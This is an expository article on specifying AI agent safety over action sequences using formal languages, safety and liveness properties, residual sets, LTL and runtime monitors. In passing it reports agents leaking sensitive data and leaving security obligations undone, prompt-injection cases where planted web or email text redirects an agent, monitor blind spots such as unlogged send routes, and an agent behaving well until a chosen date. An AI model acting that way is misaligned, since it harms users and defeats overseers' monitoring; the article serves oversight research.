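# Specifying the safety of AI agents over whole action sequences, and the formal languages this requires

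## Actions, traces and formal languages

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Some rules for agents concern a single action, such as a ban on deleting backups. Many others concern the order and completeness of actions. For example, a payment may go out only after a manager has approved it, and an agent that opens a customer's record must close it again. These rules divide whole sequences of actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Computer scientists call a set of sequences a formal language, and since the 1950s they have classified formal languages by how much memory a machine needs to recognise their members.

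### One run of an office assistant

Take an assistant that handles supplier invoices for a small company. Its log has seven kinds of entry. The assistant can *read* a confidential file, *send* a message to someone outside the company, *ask* the manager for approval, *pay* an invoice, and *open* or *close* a supplier's record. The seventh entry, *approve*, marks the manager's consent. Strictly speaking that is an event the assistant observes and not something it does, but it belongs in the log all the same, and for brevity all seven count as actions. One morning's work might look like this:

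open read ask approve pay close

In formal language terms, the seven entries form an alphabet, written Σ, and the morning's work is a word over that alphabet. The set of all finite words is Σ∗, which includes the empty word ε, the log of an assistant that has not yet done anything. A word that records a run is also called a trace. The part of the trace that has already happened is the history, or prefix, and any sequence that may follow it is a continuation. After the first three steps of the morning, the history is *open read ask*, and one possible continuation is *approve pay close*.

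The seven symbols leave out many details of a run. *Pay* is the same symbol for 50 euros and for 50,000, and the word doesn't show which file the assistant read. A component called a labeller must also turn the agent's raw text and tool calls into these symbols, and it can make mistakes. The abstraction is deliberate, though. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, points out that a given condition usually depends on only a few details of a run, so the alphabet needs to contain only those.

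Now suppose the company wants no message to leave the building once the assistant has read a confidential file. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses nearly the same rule as his first worked example. Some words over Σ satisfy it and the rest do not, so the rule amounts to a set of words, which is to say a language. Here the set has a short description:

(Σ ∖ {read})∗ (Σ ∖ {send})∗

Each sequence in the set consists of any number of actions other than *read*, followed by any number of actions other than *send*. The morning's run belongs to the set, but it would not if the assistant had also emailed the supplier a receipt after paying.

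A security requirement is a trace property if it can be stated as a set of permitted traces, so that each trace can be judged without looking at others. Schneider gives information flow as an example of a requirement that is not a trace property. Whether an outsider can infer a secret from the assistant's messages depends on what messages the assistant would have sent if the secret had been different, and no single trace contains that information.

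### The Chomsky hierarchy

Most interesting languages are infinite, so writing one down requires a finite description. No notation can describe every language, because there are as many languages of finite words as there are real numbers, but only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. Different kinds of description cover different languages, and the standard scale for comparing them is the hierarchy of grammars that the linguist Noam Chomsky worked out in the 1950s.

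In *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, Hunter (2020) presents a grammar as a list of rewriting rules. The rules use the symbols of the alphabet and auxiliary symbols, including a start symbol S. A derivation begins with S and replaces parts of the string, one rule at a time, until only symbols of the alphabet remain. With the rules S → aSb and S → ab, for example, S can become aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb. This grammar generates exactly the words made of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, written aⁿbⁿ.

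Chomsky's classes come from restricting the form of the rules. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, match each form with the simplest machine that recognises the resulting languages:

| Class | Form of the rules | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A → a or A → aB | Finite-state automaton | The current state, out of a fixed finite number | (ab)∗: the pair ab, repeated any number of times |
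| Context-free | A → α | Pushdown automaton | A state and an unlimited stack with only the top entry in reach | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive | αAβ → αγβ | Linear bounded automaton | A state and a tape proportional to the length of the input, every cell in reach | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Computably enumerable | γ → α | Turing machine | A state and an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

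Here A and B stand for auxiliary symbols and a for a symbol of the alphabet. The Greek letters stand for strings of either sort, of which only γ has to be non-empty. (Where a language contains the empty word, as (ab)∗ does, the usual convention adds a rule that lets the start symbol vanish.)

The examples show what each kind of memory adds. To check (ab)∗, a machine needs one state for "a comes next", another for "b comes next", and a dead end for mistakes. To check aⁿbⁿ, it has to count the a's, and no fixed number of states is enough for every n. With a stack, the machine can add a token for every a, remove one for every b, and accept if the stack empties just as the word ends. In the office, with *open* for a and *close* for b, the same procedure checks that the assistant closed as many records as it opened. But matching the b's uses up the tokens, so none are left for counting a third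 group of symbols. A machine with a tape can check aⁿbⁿcⁿ by going back and forth over the word, crossing out one a, one b and one c on each pass.

The computably enumerable languages in the last row of the table differ in kind from those in the other rows. A program can eventually confirm that a string belongs to such a language, but if the string does not belong, the program may run forever without giving an answer. For example, a program can simulate any given Turing machine and confirm that it halts, if it does, but no program can recognise every machine that will run forever.

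Each class strictly contains the ones above it in the table. A language belongs to a class if some grammar of the right form generates it, so a complicated description proves little about the language. For example, Hunter gives a nine-rule unrestricted grammar for the words a, aa, aaaa, aaaaaaaa and so on, whose lengths are powers of two, but a context-sensitive grammar can generate the same words. Similarly, writing a safety condition in a powerful notation does not show that the condition needs that notation.

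The pushdown automaton in the table can guess, which means that at some steps it has several possible moves, and it accepts a word if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. A context-free language is deterministic if some pushdown automaton recognises it without ever guessing. This distinction matters for anything that reads a trace while the run is still going on. The language aⁿbⁿ is deterministic, but the language of palindromes, words that are the same read backwards, is not. Delétang and colleagues list palindromes as a context-free language, with the rules P → ε, P → 0, P → 1, P → 0P0 and P → 1P1. A pushdown automaton can store the first half of a palindrome and compare it with the second, but nothing in the word marks the middle, so the automaton has to guess where to switch from storing to comparing. It would not need to guess if a special symbol marked the middle.

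Finite-state machines can recognise the same languages whether or not they are allowed to guess. A program can track the set of states a guessing machine might be in, and a finite number of states gives only a finite number of such sets. This method does not always work for machines with stacks, because there is no limit to the number of different stacks the program might have to track.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

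The Chomsky classes sort conditions by the memory needed to check them. The distinction between safety and liveness concerns when a violation becomes certain. Lamport (1977) introduced it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, which deals with programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Lamport later said he was generalising the older notions of partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (the program does stop), because few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate.

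"Something bad" is too vague to prove theorems about. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it precise without saying anything about what counts as bad. They required only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. Let T be the set of all traces, finite or infinite, and P the set of permitted ones. Then P is a safety property if, for every trace t in T,

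t ∉ P ⟹ there is a finite prefix h of t such that hc ∉ P for every c ∈ T.

In words, if P excludes a trace, then some finite prefix of that trace, called a bad prefix, has no acceptable continuation. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a bad prefix minimal if no shorter prefix of it is bad, and note that every extension of a bad prefix is also bad.

The rule against sending after reading fits the definition. *Read ask send* is a minimal bad prefix, while *read ask* is not a bad prefix because the assistant can still finish without sending anything. The continuation c in the formula may also be empty, so if P permits a finite trace, it permits every prefix of that trace. Roşu takes this closure under prefixes as the definition of safety for finite traces. In practice, this means that a condition is not a safety property if it accepts a finished piece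 of work but rejects the same work broken off halfway.

### Liveness and completion conditions

A liveness property is one that no history can rule out. However the run has gone so far, some continuation still satisfies the condition:

for every h ∈ Σ∗ there is a c ∈ T such that hc ∈ P.

*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives an equivalent definition of liveness, that the prefixes of the traces in P make up the whole of Σ∗. "Every *ask* eventually gets an *approve*" is an example, since a manager who has been silent for a week may still answer. The good thing can also be an infinite series of events, as in Alpern and Schneider's example of a process that must keep making progress.

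Many conditions combine safety and liveness. In "The invoice eventually gets paid, and not before approval", the first part is a liveness requirement and the second is a safety requirement. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property permits every trace without a bad prefix for P, and the liveness property permits every trace that is in P or has a bad prefix for P.

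For an agent whose runs end, the part of a specification that requires something to happen is usually a completion condition, a requirement on the finished trace. For example, a completion condition might require the assistant to leave no record open. The trace *open read* violates this condition if the run is over, but not if the assistant is still working. The trace is the same in both cases, so whoever checks the condition has to know whether the run has ended.

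Roşu has an example that shows how easily the requirement gets lost. A client receives a one-time key with the instruction to activate it, use it at most once, and close it. Two complete runs obey the instruction: *activate close* and *activate use close*. Roşu turns this into a safety property by admitting all prefixes, which gives five permitted traces:

ε, activate, activate close, activate use, activate use close

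A monitor (a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether the condition holds) can now raise an alarm at a second use. But the safety property, which still constrains the order of events, no longer requires the client to finish, so *activate* on its own is now a permitted trace.

Adding a deadline can turn such an obligation into a safety property. Schneider's example is availability, the requirement that nobody be denied a resource. No finite history violates this requirement if it means only that nobody waits forever, but if it sets a maximum wait in seconds, any history in which somebody has waited longer is a bad prefix. The same applies to "every record closes within an hour of opening", as long as the log keeps recording the passage of time after the assistant stops. Otherwise, the log may end before it shows that the hour has passed.

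### The everyday word and the technical one

The technical term "safety property" is defined without reference to harm, unlike the ordinary word "safe", which describes a system that does no serious harm. "The assistant never opens two records in a row" is a safety property even if nobody would mind its violation. "The hospital's dosing system eventually restarts the infusion it paused" is a liveness property, even though a patient could die if the system violated it.

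The two senses also differ on inaction. An assistant that never acts produces the empty trace, which satisfies every safety property that at least one trace satisfies. Schneider observes that ruling out further executions never violates a safety property, even when a policy is so strict that it permits no execution at all. In the everyday sense, however, inaction can be dangerous, especially in the middle of a task. A safety condition in the everyday sense may therefore be a safety property, a liveness property or a mixture, and the difference affects what a monitor can enforce during the run.

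Some papers define all these terms only for infinite traces. Alpern and Schneider do this by treating a run that stops as if it repeated its last state forever. Infinite traces suit operating systems and network services, which have no planned end, and linear temporal logic, a widely used notation for conditions with operators such as "always" and "until". Roşu objects that nobody has ever observed an infinite run, and that expressing the one-time key as an infinite-trace property would be artificial. Agent logs are also finite. But an assistant that runs indefinitely has no last action that its designers could name in advance, and "every request eventually gets an answer" most naturally describes a service that never shuts down. Schneider's definitions therefore cover both finite and infinite traces.

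The Chomsky classes apply to finite words, but they can still be used for safety properties because a bad prefix is finite even when the full trace is infinite. The set of bad prefixes is therefore a formal language of finite words, and its class determines how much memory a machine needs to recognise a violation when it happens.

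## Why the safety of an action depends on what came before and what follows

### The same message in two runs

Access control rules usually cover single requests, such as whether a particular program may read a file. The office rule against sending messages after reading a confidential file cannot be written this way, because it depends on the order of actions. A message sent before the file is read (*send read*) is allowed, but the same message to the same recipient breaks the rule if it is sent afterwards (*read send*). A guard that checks each action on its own cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must either block all outgoing mail or allow all of it.

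The guard lacks only a record of whether a read has occurred. Schneider's automaton for this rule records this with two states, one for runs without a read so far and one for runs with a read. The second state has no transition for a send, so if the program attempts a send after a read, the mechanism running the automaton alongside it halts the program.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested how well monitors catch an agent's violations when they have different amounts of information about its earlier actions. The agent, Claude Sonnet, worked through 40 simulated tasks, from client correspondence to debugging, and 72 of the resulting 357 traces were kept for testing. In 38 of the 72, the agent committed a violation, such as passing on sensitive data it had read earlier. A second model that judged each step without seeing any earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violating runs and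 raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe ones. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9%, but false alarms rose to 47.1%. The paper's own monitor, which keeps a running summary of the whole history, caught 94.7% with 11.8% false alarms. The comparison favours this monitor because the paper defines a violation in terms of the same summary. Still, a monitor that sees only the last three actions cannot take into account sensitive data the agent read five steps ago.

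### Work that must not stop halfway

An action can also be unsafe because of what has to come after it. In *Using Formal Languages*, a talk on AI safety, McIlraith (2024) described a robot that helps a person out of a car. The robot opens the door nearest the person, helps them stand, moves them clear of the door, closes it and walks them to the pavement. Each step is helpful, but if the robot stops after the third, the person is left standing in the road, less safe than if it had never opened the door. McIlraith concluded that completing half of the instructions should not earn half of the reward. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, a scheme that gives one point per step would award this robot three points out of five.

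Coding agents often leave safety-critical work undone. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say an agent has left an "obligation" unfulfilled when it doesn't take a safety-critical action that it should have taken. In their simplest example, an agent uses a secret key for a legitimate purpose and then fails to remove it. They examined runs on SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security, and counted only runs whose code worked. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action, with some runs doing both. A language model assigned the labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

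Some of these obligations are also hard to find in a log. In one run, with a different model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a web application but left out the check that rejects expired sessions. A labeller would have to understand the code to notice the omission. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 240 runs that human experts had checked, and the best model found just under half of the unfulfilled obligations.

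### Residual sets

A single definition covers both kinds of dependence. Let P be the set of permitted finished traces. The residual set of a history h contains every continuation that would complete h correctly:

R(h) = { t ∈ Σ∗ : ht ∈ P }

*Quotient Complexity of Regular Languages* (Brzozowski, 2009) calls R(h) the left quotient of P by h. If R(h) is empty, h is a bad prefix. If R(h) contains the empty word ε, the agent may stop where it is. If R(h) is nonempty but does not contain ε, the run can still end acceptably, but the agent must not stop yet. An action a after the history h is therefore acceptable only if R(ha) is nonempty.

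If we set aside approvals and payments for now, the office assistant must follow two rules at once. Under the first, it must not send anything after reading a confidential file. Under the second, it may open only one supplier's record at a time and must close it before the run ends.

| History h | Continuations in R(h) | May the assistant stop? | May it send next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | Close the record, treat any later records correctly, and never send after a read | No | Yes |
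| *open read* | Close the record, treat any later records correctly, and never send | No | No, R(*open read send*) is empty |
| *open read close* | Treat any later records correctly, and never send | Yes | No, R(*open read close send*) is empty |

The read in the past rules out sending, and the missing *close* rules out stopping.

The robot's instruction is even simpler to write down, since P contains only the empty trace ε and the complete series of five steps. After three steps, the only continuation in the residual set is to close the door and walk the person to the pavement. The robot may decline to start, because P contains ε, but once it has opened the door it may not stop until the end. P is therefore not a safety property in the technical sense.

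A non-empty residual set does not guarantee a good ending, because it contains all the good endings that the rules leave open, whether or not the agent can reach one. Suppose the office adds a rule that the manager must approve every request before the run ends. R(*ask*) is then non-empty, but all its members contain *approve*, and the assistant cannot make the manager approve anything. Likewise, the robot's battery may fail while the person is getting up.

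### How many histories a judge has to tell apart

With seven symbols there are about 80 quadrillion possible histories of twenty steps. Judging whether a history follows the two office rules only requires sorting the histories into five groups. Those that have broken neither rule fall into four groups, each with its own residual set, depending on whether the assistant has read a confidential file and whether a record is open. The fifth group contains the histories that have already broken a rule, and its residual set is empty.

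John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that, for any condition on finite traces, the number of different residual sets equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine that recognises the permitted traces. This number therefore measures the memory needed to check the condition. If it is finite, the permitted traces form a regular language; otherwise, no finite-state machine can check the condition.

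A machine that classifies every trace correctly needs at least one state for each residual set. Suppose two histories have different residual sets, so that some continuation completes one of them correctly but not the other. If the machine were in the same state after both histories, it would also be in the same state after that continuation, so it would give the same verdict on both traces and be wrong about one.

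One state for each distinct set R(h) is also enough, because R(ha) depends only on R(h) and a. It consists of the sequences in R(h) that begin with a, with that first a removed. The machine starts with R(ε), which is P itself, updates the set after every action, and accepts if the set it has reached contains ε.

Brzozowski calls the number of residual sets the quotient complexity of the language. It measures how much history matters. For the robot's instruction it is seven: one set before the start, one after each of the five steps, and the empty set. But if the office assistant may have any number of records open at once and must close them all, it is infinite. After n openings the shortest way to finish is n closings, so every n has its own residual set.

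The number of states a rule needs depends on the alphabet. If the log distinguished between suppliers, a rule about closing the right supplier's record would need more states than a rule about closing a record.

### Folding history into the state

The standard model in much of the theory of planning and reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an action's effect and reward depend only on the current state and the action. Someone used to this model may object that safety also depends only on these, and that history seems to matter only because the state description is incomplete. If the state records that the assistant has read a confidential file, a simple rule can forbid sending in every state with that record.

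In principle the objection is right. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give a small example in which an agent moves between two states and earns a reward only the first time it reaches a goal. Adding one bit to each state, to record whether the agent has already reached the goal, produces an equivalent process with four states and no dependence on history. They credit the general method to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

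Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, use automata to track conditions such as the requirement that a robot have permission before it enters a restricted area. They build the smallest automaton for each condition and run all the automata alongside the original process. Each new state consists of the original process's state and the current state of every automaton.

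By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the states of each smallest automaton correspond one to one to the residual sets of its condition. Including history in the state therefore means storing the residual set. Storing less would give the same verdict on histories that call for different ones, and storing more would add details that make no difference to the condition. The environment sometimes already stores part of this information. For example, the assistant can check the database to see whether a record is open, but it usually can't tell from a file whether someone has read it.

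The objection therefore leaves two practical questions, how large the state has to be and whether anyone can observe it. Size matters because, as Thiébaux and colleagues note, many planning methods become less effective as the number of states grows. Brzozowski shows that if one condition has m residual sets and another has n, requiring both gives at most mn. Each of the two office rules has three residual sets, so the bound is nine. A judge who reports only pass or fail needs just five, because all failed runs can be treated alike, but a judge who must also report which rules the assistant has broken needs all nine. Brafman and colleagues prove the general version for conditions with separate rewards, showing that if each condition's automaton is as small as possible, the combined automaton is too.

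Ten unrelated rules with three states each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but a monitor can store the current combination as ten small numbers and update each one separately. In 2000, Schneider observed that the security policies of real systems seemed to need only modest storage, and he saw no reason to expect more specialised policies to be different.

Observing an agent's actions is harder. Schneider's two-state automaton works only if the log records every way of sending a message as a send, and he warned that some ways might lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run its own scripts has many ways to send messages that the log might miss. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor is also limited in what it can observe. It classifies actions mainly by tool and file, and it cannot inspect an email's text to check whether the agent removed the personal data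 before sending it.

Their monitor also uses a plausible state that leaves out something important, the order of actions. It records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how reversible its latest action was (three levels), which makes 60 combinations. An agent that reads credentials and then sends a message gets the entries "credentials", "network" and "irreversible", and the monitor counts this as a violation. Suppose another agent sends a message, then reads the credentials, then permanently deletes a local file. Under the published update rule it ends with the same three entries, although it has sent nothing since the read. For the rule against sending after reading, the first history has an empty residual set and the second does not, so any verdict based on this state alone is wrong for one of them.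 Schneider's automaton classifies both correctly with two states because it tracks whether the read came before the send.

### Judging an action against its context

Designers who do not know which parts of the history will matter can keep all of it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, take this approach and define security as a relation between an action and its execution context. The context consists of the user's request, all earlier actions and observations, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the sources that are currently authenticated, and a graph of permissions for passing on information. An action is secure in its context if it meets four conditions:

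- The run as a whole pursues an authorised objective.
- The action itself serves that objective.
- The instructions behind it come from authenticated sources.
- Any data it transmits goes only where the permissions allow.

Their main reason is that filters which look only at content block some legitimate instructions and let some malicious ones through. A recipe website may contain the instruction to bake something at 350°F, and a malicious email may contain the instruction to forward all customer data. Both instructions come from outsiders, but an agent cooking from the recipe should follow the first, and an agent summarising emails should ignore the second. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, in which a detector of planted instructions cut the success rate of attacks by 86% but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0%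 to 41.5%.

The context includes the entire history, so it holds enough information to judge an action, but reaching a verdict from it is difficult. The framework leaves this to five idealised functions, which determine, for example, which input caused an action and whether the action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can only approximate these functions. They also describe a violation that the four conditions miss, in which an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later gives everyone access to the repository. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file. Siu and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the list of conditions is complete, although it covers the attacks in the 87 papers they analysed.

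Their formula also has a logical gap. Its condition on sources allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's objective. But another part of the formula already requires every action to serve that objective, so the condition on sources excludes nothing further. In one of their examples, text on a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use, and the agent obeys. They classify this as a violation of the condition on sources, but the purchase serves the objective, so the condition as written is satisfied.

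Unfinished work is also a problem for the formula, which applies only when the agent acts. A robot that stops in the road takes no further action to check, and its first three steps all served the objective. A judge using residual sets would object to the stop itself, because the empty sequence, ε, is not in the set.

### Limiting the number of actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) doubts that anyone can observe, or even define, the state relevant to human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Nobody knows which features of the world would warn of such an event. However, developers do know which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record the ones it does take. Osogami therefore proposes that regulators judge sequences of actions without reference to the starting state.

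The simplest form of the proposal limits how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. Regulators may allow T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, and the limit can rise again if those longer runs also go well. Developers would submit the list of actions, the limit they want and their evidence from shorter sequences. An agent that reached the limit would shut down or continue under human supervision. The rule would also cover agents whose abilities come mainly from computation while they run, since existing thresholds for training computation can miss them.

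The argument assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe if the preceding T − 1 actions were safe, so Osogami would prohibit giving agents actions such as launching a nuclear weapon. Even then, the evidence will be limited, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Osogami also points out that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance.

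Length is also a crude measure. A judge who enforces a limit of T actions needs T + 2 states, one for each count from zero to T and one for runs over the limit. These states record only the count, so *send read* and *read send* lead to the same state. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct measure of risk and suggests that regulators could compare sequences in other ways. But a record of the agent's actions alone would still omit the manager's approval, which is an observed event. The record would be *ask pay* whether or not the manager agreed in between. Adding a few such events to the log would solve this problem without requiring anyone to observe the whole state of the world.

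A limit on the number of actions can even cause the harm in McIlraith's example. If the robot may take only four actions, it closes the car door and then shuts down, leaving the person in the road. Any enforcement method that works by halting the agent carries this risk. The robot could avoid it here by checking the limit and the instruction together before it acts. Only the empty trace satisfies both, so opening the door would leave the residual set empty, and the robot would not begin.

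## Theory: conditions that need only finite memory

The robot's instruction, Osogami's limit on the number of actions and the ban on sending after a read are all regular languages, since each has finitely many residual sets. Most rules about the order of a few kinds of action are regular too. Engineers usually write such rules as logical formulas, which software then converts to automata.

### Linear temporal logic

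The most common notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for proving programs correct. The simplest formula is the name of an action, such as *pay*, which holds at every step where the log contains that action. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to other steps of the trace:

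| Operator | Name | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| N φ | weak next | φ holds at the next step, or there is no next step |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at this step or a later one |
| G φ | always | φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that |
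| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at this step and at every later one |
| Y φ | yesterday | there is a previous step and φ holds there |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds at this step or an earlier one, and φ holds at every step after that, up to this one |

"Until" counts only from the current step onwards. In symbols, for a trace t of length m,

t, i ⊨ φ U ψ ⟺ there is a j with i ≤ j ≤ m such that t, j ⊨ ψ, and t, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

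X and U are enough to define the other forward-looking operators. For example, F φ is short for *true* U φ, and G φ for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step.

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces. The version for finite traces, LTLf, has the same syntax, but some formulas change their meaning because the trace has an end. X φ and N φ are equivalent on an infinite trace, but at the last step of a finite trace X φ is always false and N φ is always true. The formula G F *approve* changes even more. On an infinite trace it means that the manager never stops giving approvals, but on a finite trace it means only that the last action is an approval, because the formula requires an approval at or after every step, including the last.

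Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, observe that people who model business processes rarely use the full freedom of LTLf. They choose from a fixed set of patterns, most often those of a language called Declare. Four of these patterns cover common kinds of safety rule:

| Kind of rule | Office example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden order | No message after reading a confidential file | G(*read* → ¬F *send*) |
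| Prerequisite | No payment before the first approval | ¬*pay* W *approve* |
| Obligation before finishing | After opening a record, close one before the run ends | G(*open* → F *close*) |
| Fixed limit | At most one payment | G(*pay* → ¬X F *pay*) |

The third formula is adequate only if the assistant never has two records open at once. The trace *open open close* satisfies it, since a *close* follows each *open*, but leaves one record open.

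### A rule about payments

The prerequisite in the table is also too weak for a careful company, because a single approval in January would cover every payment for the rest of the year. Suppose the company instead requires that each payment have an approval given since the last payment. Declare has a pattern for this too, called alternate precedence. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, write it with past operators:

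G(*pay* → Y(¬*pay* S *approve*))

That is, whenever the assistant pays, there must be an approval at some earlier step and no payment between the two. Chiariello and colleagues express the same rule with future operators only:

(¬*pay* W *approve*) ∧ G(*pay* → N(¬*pay* W *approve*))

The first part forbids payments until an approval arrives, and the second part renews the ban after every payment. The formula needs the weak next because, with X in its place, a run that ended with a properly approved payment would break the rule. Such details are easy to get wrong, and Chiariello and colleagues had to adjust an earlier published formula for this pattern to match the informal description.

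Past operators make many rules easier to write but do not make LTL more expressive. Dov Gabbay found an algorithm that removes them from any formula, as *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) recounts.

### From the rule to an automaton

The residual sets of the payment rule lead directly to its automaton. At the start, the assistant must not pay before an approval. If it asks, reads or sends, the permitted continuations stay the same, so these actions lead back to the starting state. An approval leads to a new state in which the assistant may pay. Further approvals change nothing, and a payment leads back to the start. If the assistant pays without a new approval, no continuation can repair the run, so the residual set is empty. No other sets can arise, and the automaton is complete:

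| State | *approve* leads to | *pay* leads to | Any other action leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Waiting | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Waiting and Cleared are accepting states, so a run may end in either. In both runs below, the assistant makes a correct first payment. In the second, it then asks for another approval but pays before the manager answers.

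| Step | Good run | State afterwards | Bad run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ask* | Waiting | *ask* | Waiting |
| 2 | *approve* | Cleared | *approve* | Cleared |
| 3 | *pay* | Waiting | *pay* | Waiting |
| 4 | *approve* | Cleared | *ask* | Waiting |
| 5 | *pay* | Waiting | *pay* | Violated |

The automaton also rejects *approve approve pay pay*, because the rule does not let approvals accumulate. If the company let the manager approve any number of payments in advance, the monitor would have to count the unused approvals, and no finite number of states would be enough.

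### Rewriting the formula as the run goes on

A monitor can also do without an automaton and work on the formula itself. After each action it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. This technique is called progression. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the rules for infinite traces. If prg(φ, a) stands for the result of progressing φ through the action a, the main rules are:

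- prg(b, a) is *true* if the action b is the same as a, and *false* otherwise.
- prg(X φ, a) = φ
- prg(F φ, a) = prg(φ, a) ∨ F φ
- prg(G φ, a) = prg(φ, a) ∧ G φ
- prg(φ U ψ, a) = prg(ψ, a) ∨ (prg(φ, a) ∧ φ U ψ)

Progression goes through "not", "and" and "or" unchanged, and weak until follows the same rule as until. To apply this to the payment rule, let B stand for ¬*pay* W *approve* and C for G(*pay* → N B). The rule is then B ∧ C, and the bad run rewrites it as follows:

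| Action | What happens to the formula | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *ask* | Neither an approval nor a payment has occurred, so both parts stay as they are | B ∧ C |
| *approve* | B becomes *true* and drops out | C |
| *pay* | C stays, and its condition on payments brings B back | B ∧ C |
| *ask* | No change | B ∧ C |
| *pay* | B becomes *false* ∨ (*false* ∧ B), which is *false* | *false* |

The remaining formulas B ∧ C, C and *false* correspond exactly to the states Waiting, Cleared and Violated. The correspondence holds because, as Bauer and Falcone prove, an action followed by a continuation satisfies φ if and only if the continuation satisfies the progressed formula. A progressed formula therefore describes a residual set.

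If the run ends, the remaining formula determines the outcome. Any outstanding F or U has failed, while any remaining G or W has held. On finite traces, the monitor must also store whether another step is required, as with X, or not, as with N. For B ∧ C the result is *true*, so the assistant may stop while it waits for an approval.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, prefer progression to automata for monitoring AI agents. With progression, a company can add a rule during operation without building a new automaton, and the monitor can report which rule the agent broke. People can also read the remaining formula, and the monitor can add it to the agent's prompt as a reminder of what the agent still has to do.

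Progression has two disadvantages: formulas may grow during the run unless the monitor simplifies them, and the monitor can overlook a violation. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but cite Bauer and Falcone's opinion that such cases are rare in real specifications. But they could be more common when rules come from different authors. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to send a receipt before it finishes, F *send*, and another forbids sending after a read. Once the assistant reads a confidential file without having sent the receipt, no continuation satisfies both rules. A monitor that progresses them separately is left with F *send* and a ban on sending, and reports no violation. To detect it, the monitor would have to test whether the remaining formulas can hold together, which can take a lot of computation. A minimised automaton for the two rules combined would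 enter its rejecting state immediately after the read.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

While a run is still going on, it may be too early to tell whether a rule will be satisfied or violated, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A rule is violated if no continuation of the run can satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation satisfies it, and undecided otherwise. The paper shows how to turn any LTL formula into the smallest deterministic monitor that reports each violation or satisfaction as early as possible.

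Under this scheme, the payment rule is never satisfied during a run, because the assistant can always pay without approval later. It stays undecided until the assistant violates it. By contrast, the requirement that the manager approve at least once, F *approve*, is satisfied at the first approval and cannot be violated while the run continues.

For some rules on infinite traces, a monitor can never conclude that the rule is satisfied or that it is violated. One example is the liveness property that every request eventually gets an approval, because a pending request may still be approved and the assistant may always ask again. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) notes that no monitor can decide a similar condition, that an action occur infinitely often.

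If runs end, a monitor can say more about undecided rules. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, distinguish rules that would hold if the run stopped now from rules that would not. All the verdicts correspond to properties of the residual set R(h):

| Verdict | R(h) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | Is empty | The payment rule after *pay* |
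| Undecided, violated for now | Is not empty, but lacks ε | G(*open* → F *close*) after *open* |
| Undecided, satisfied for now | Contains ε, but not every sequence | The payment rule after *approve* |
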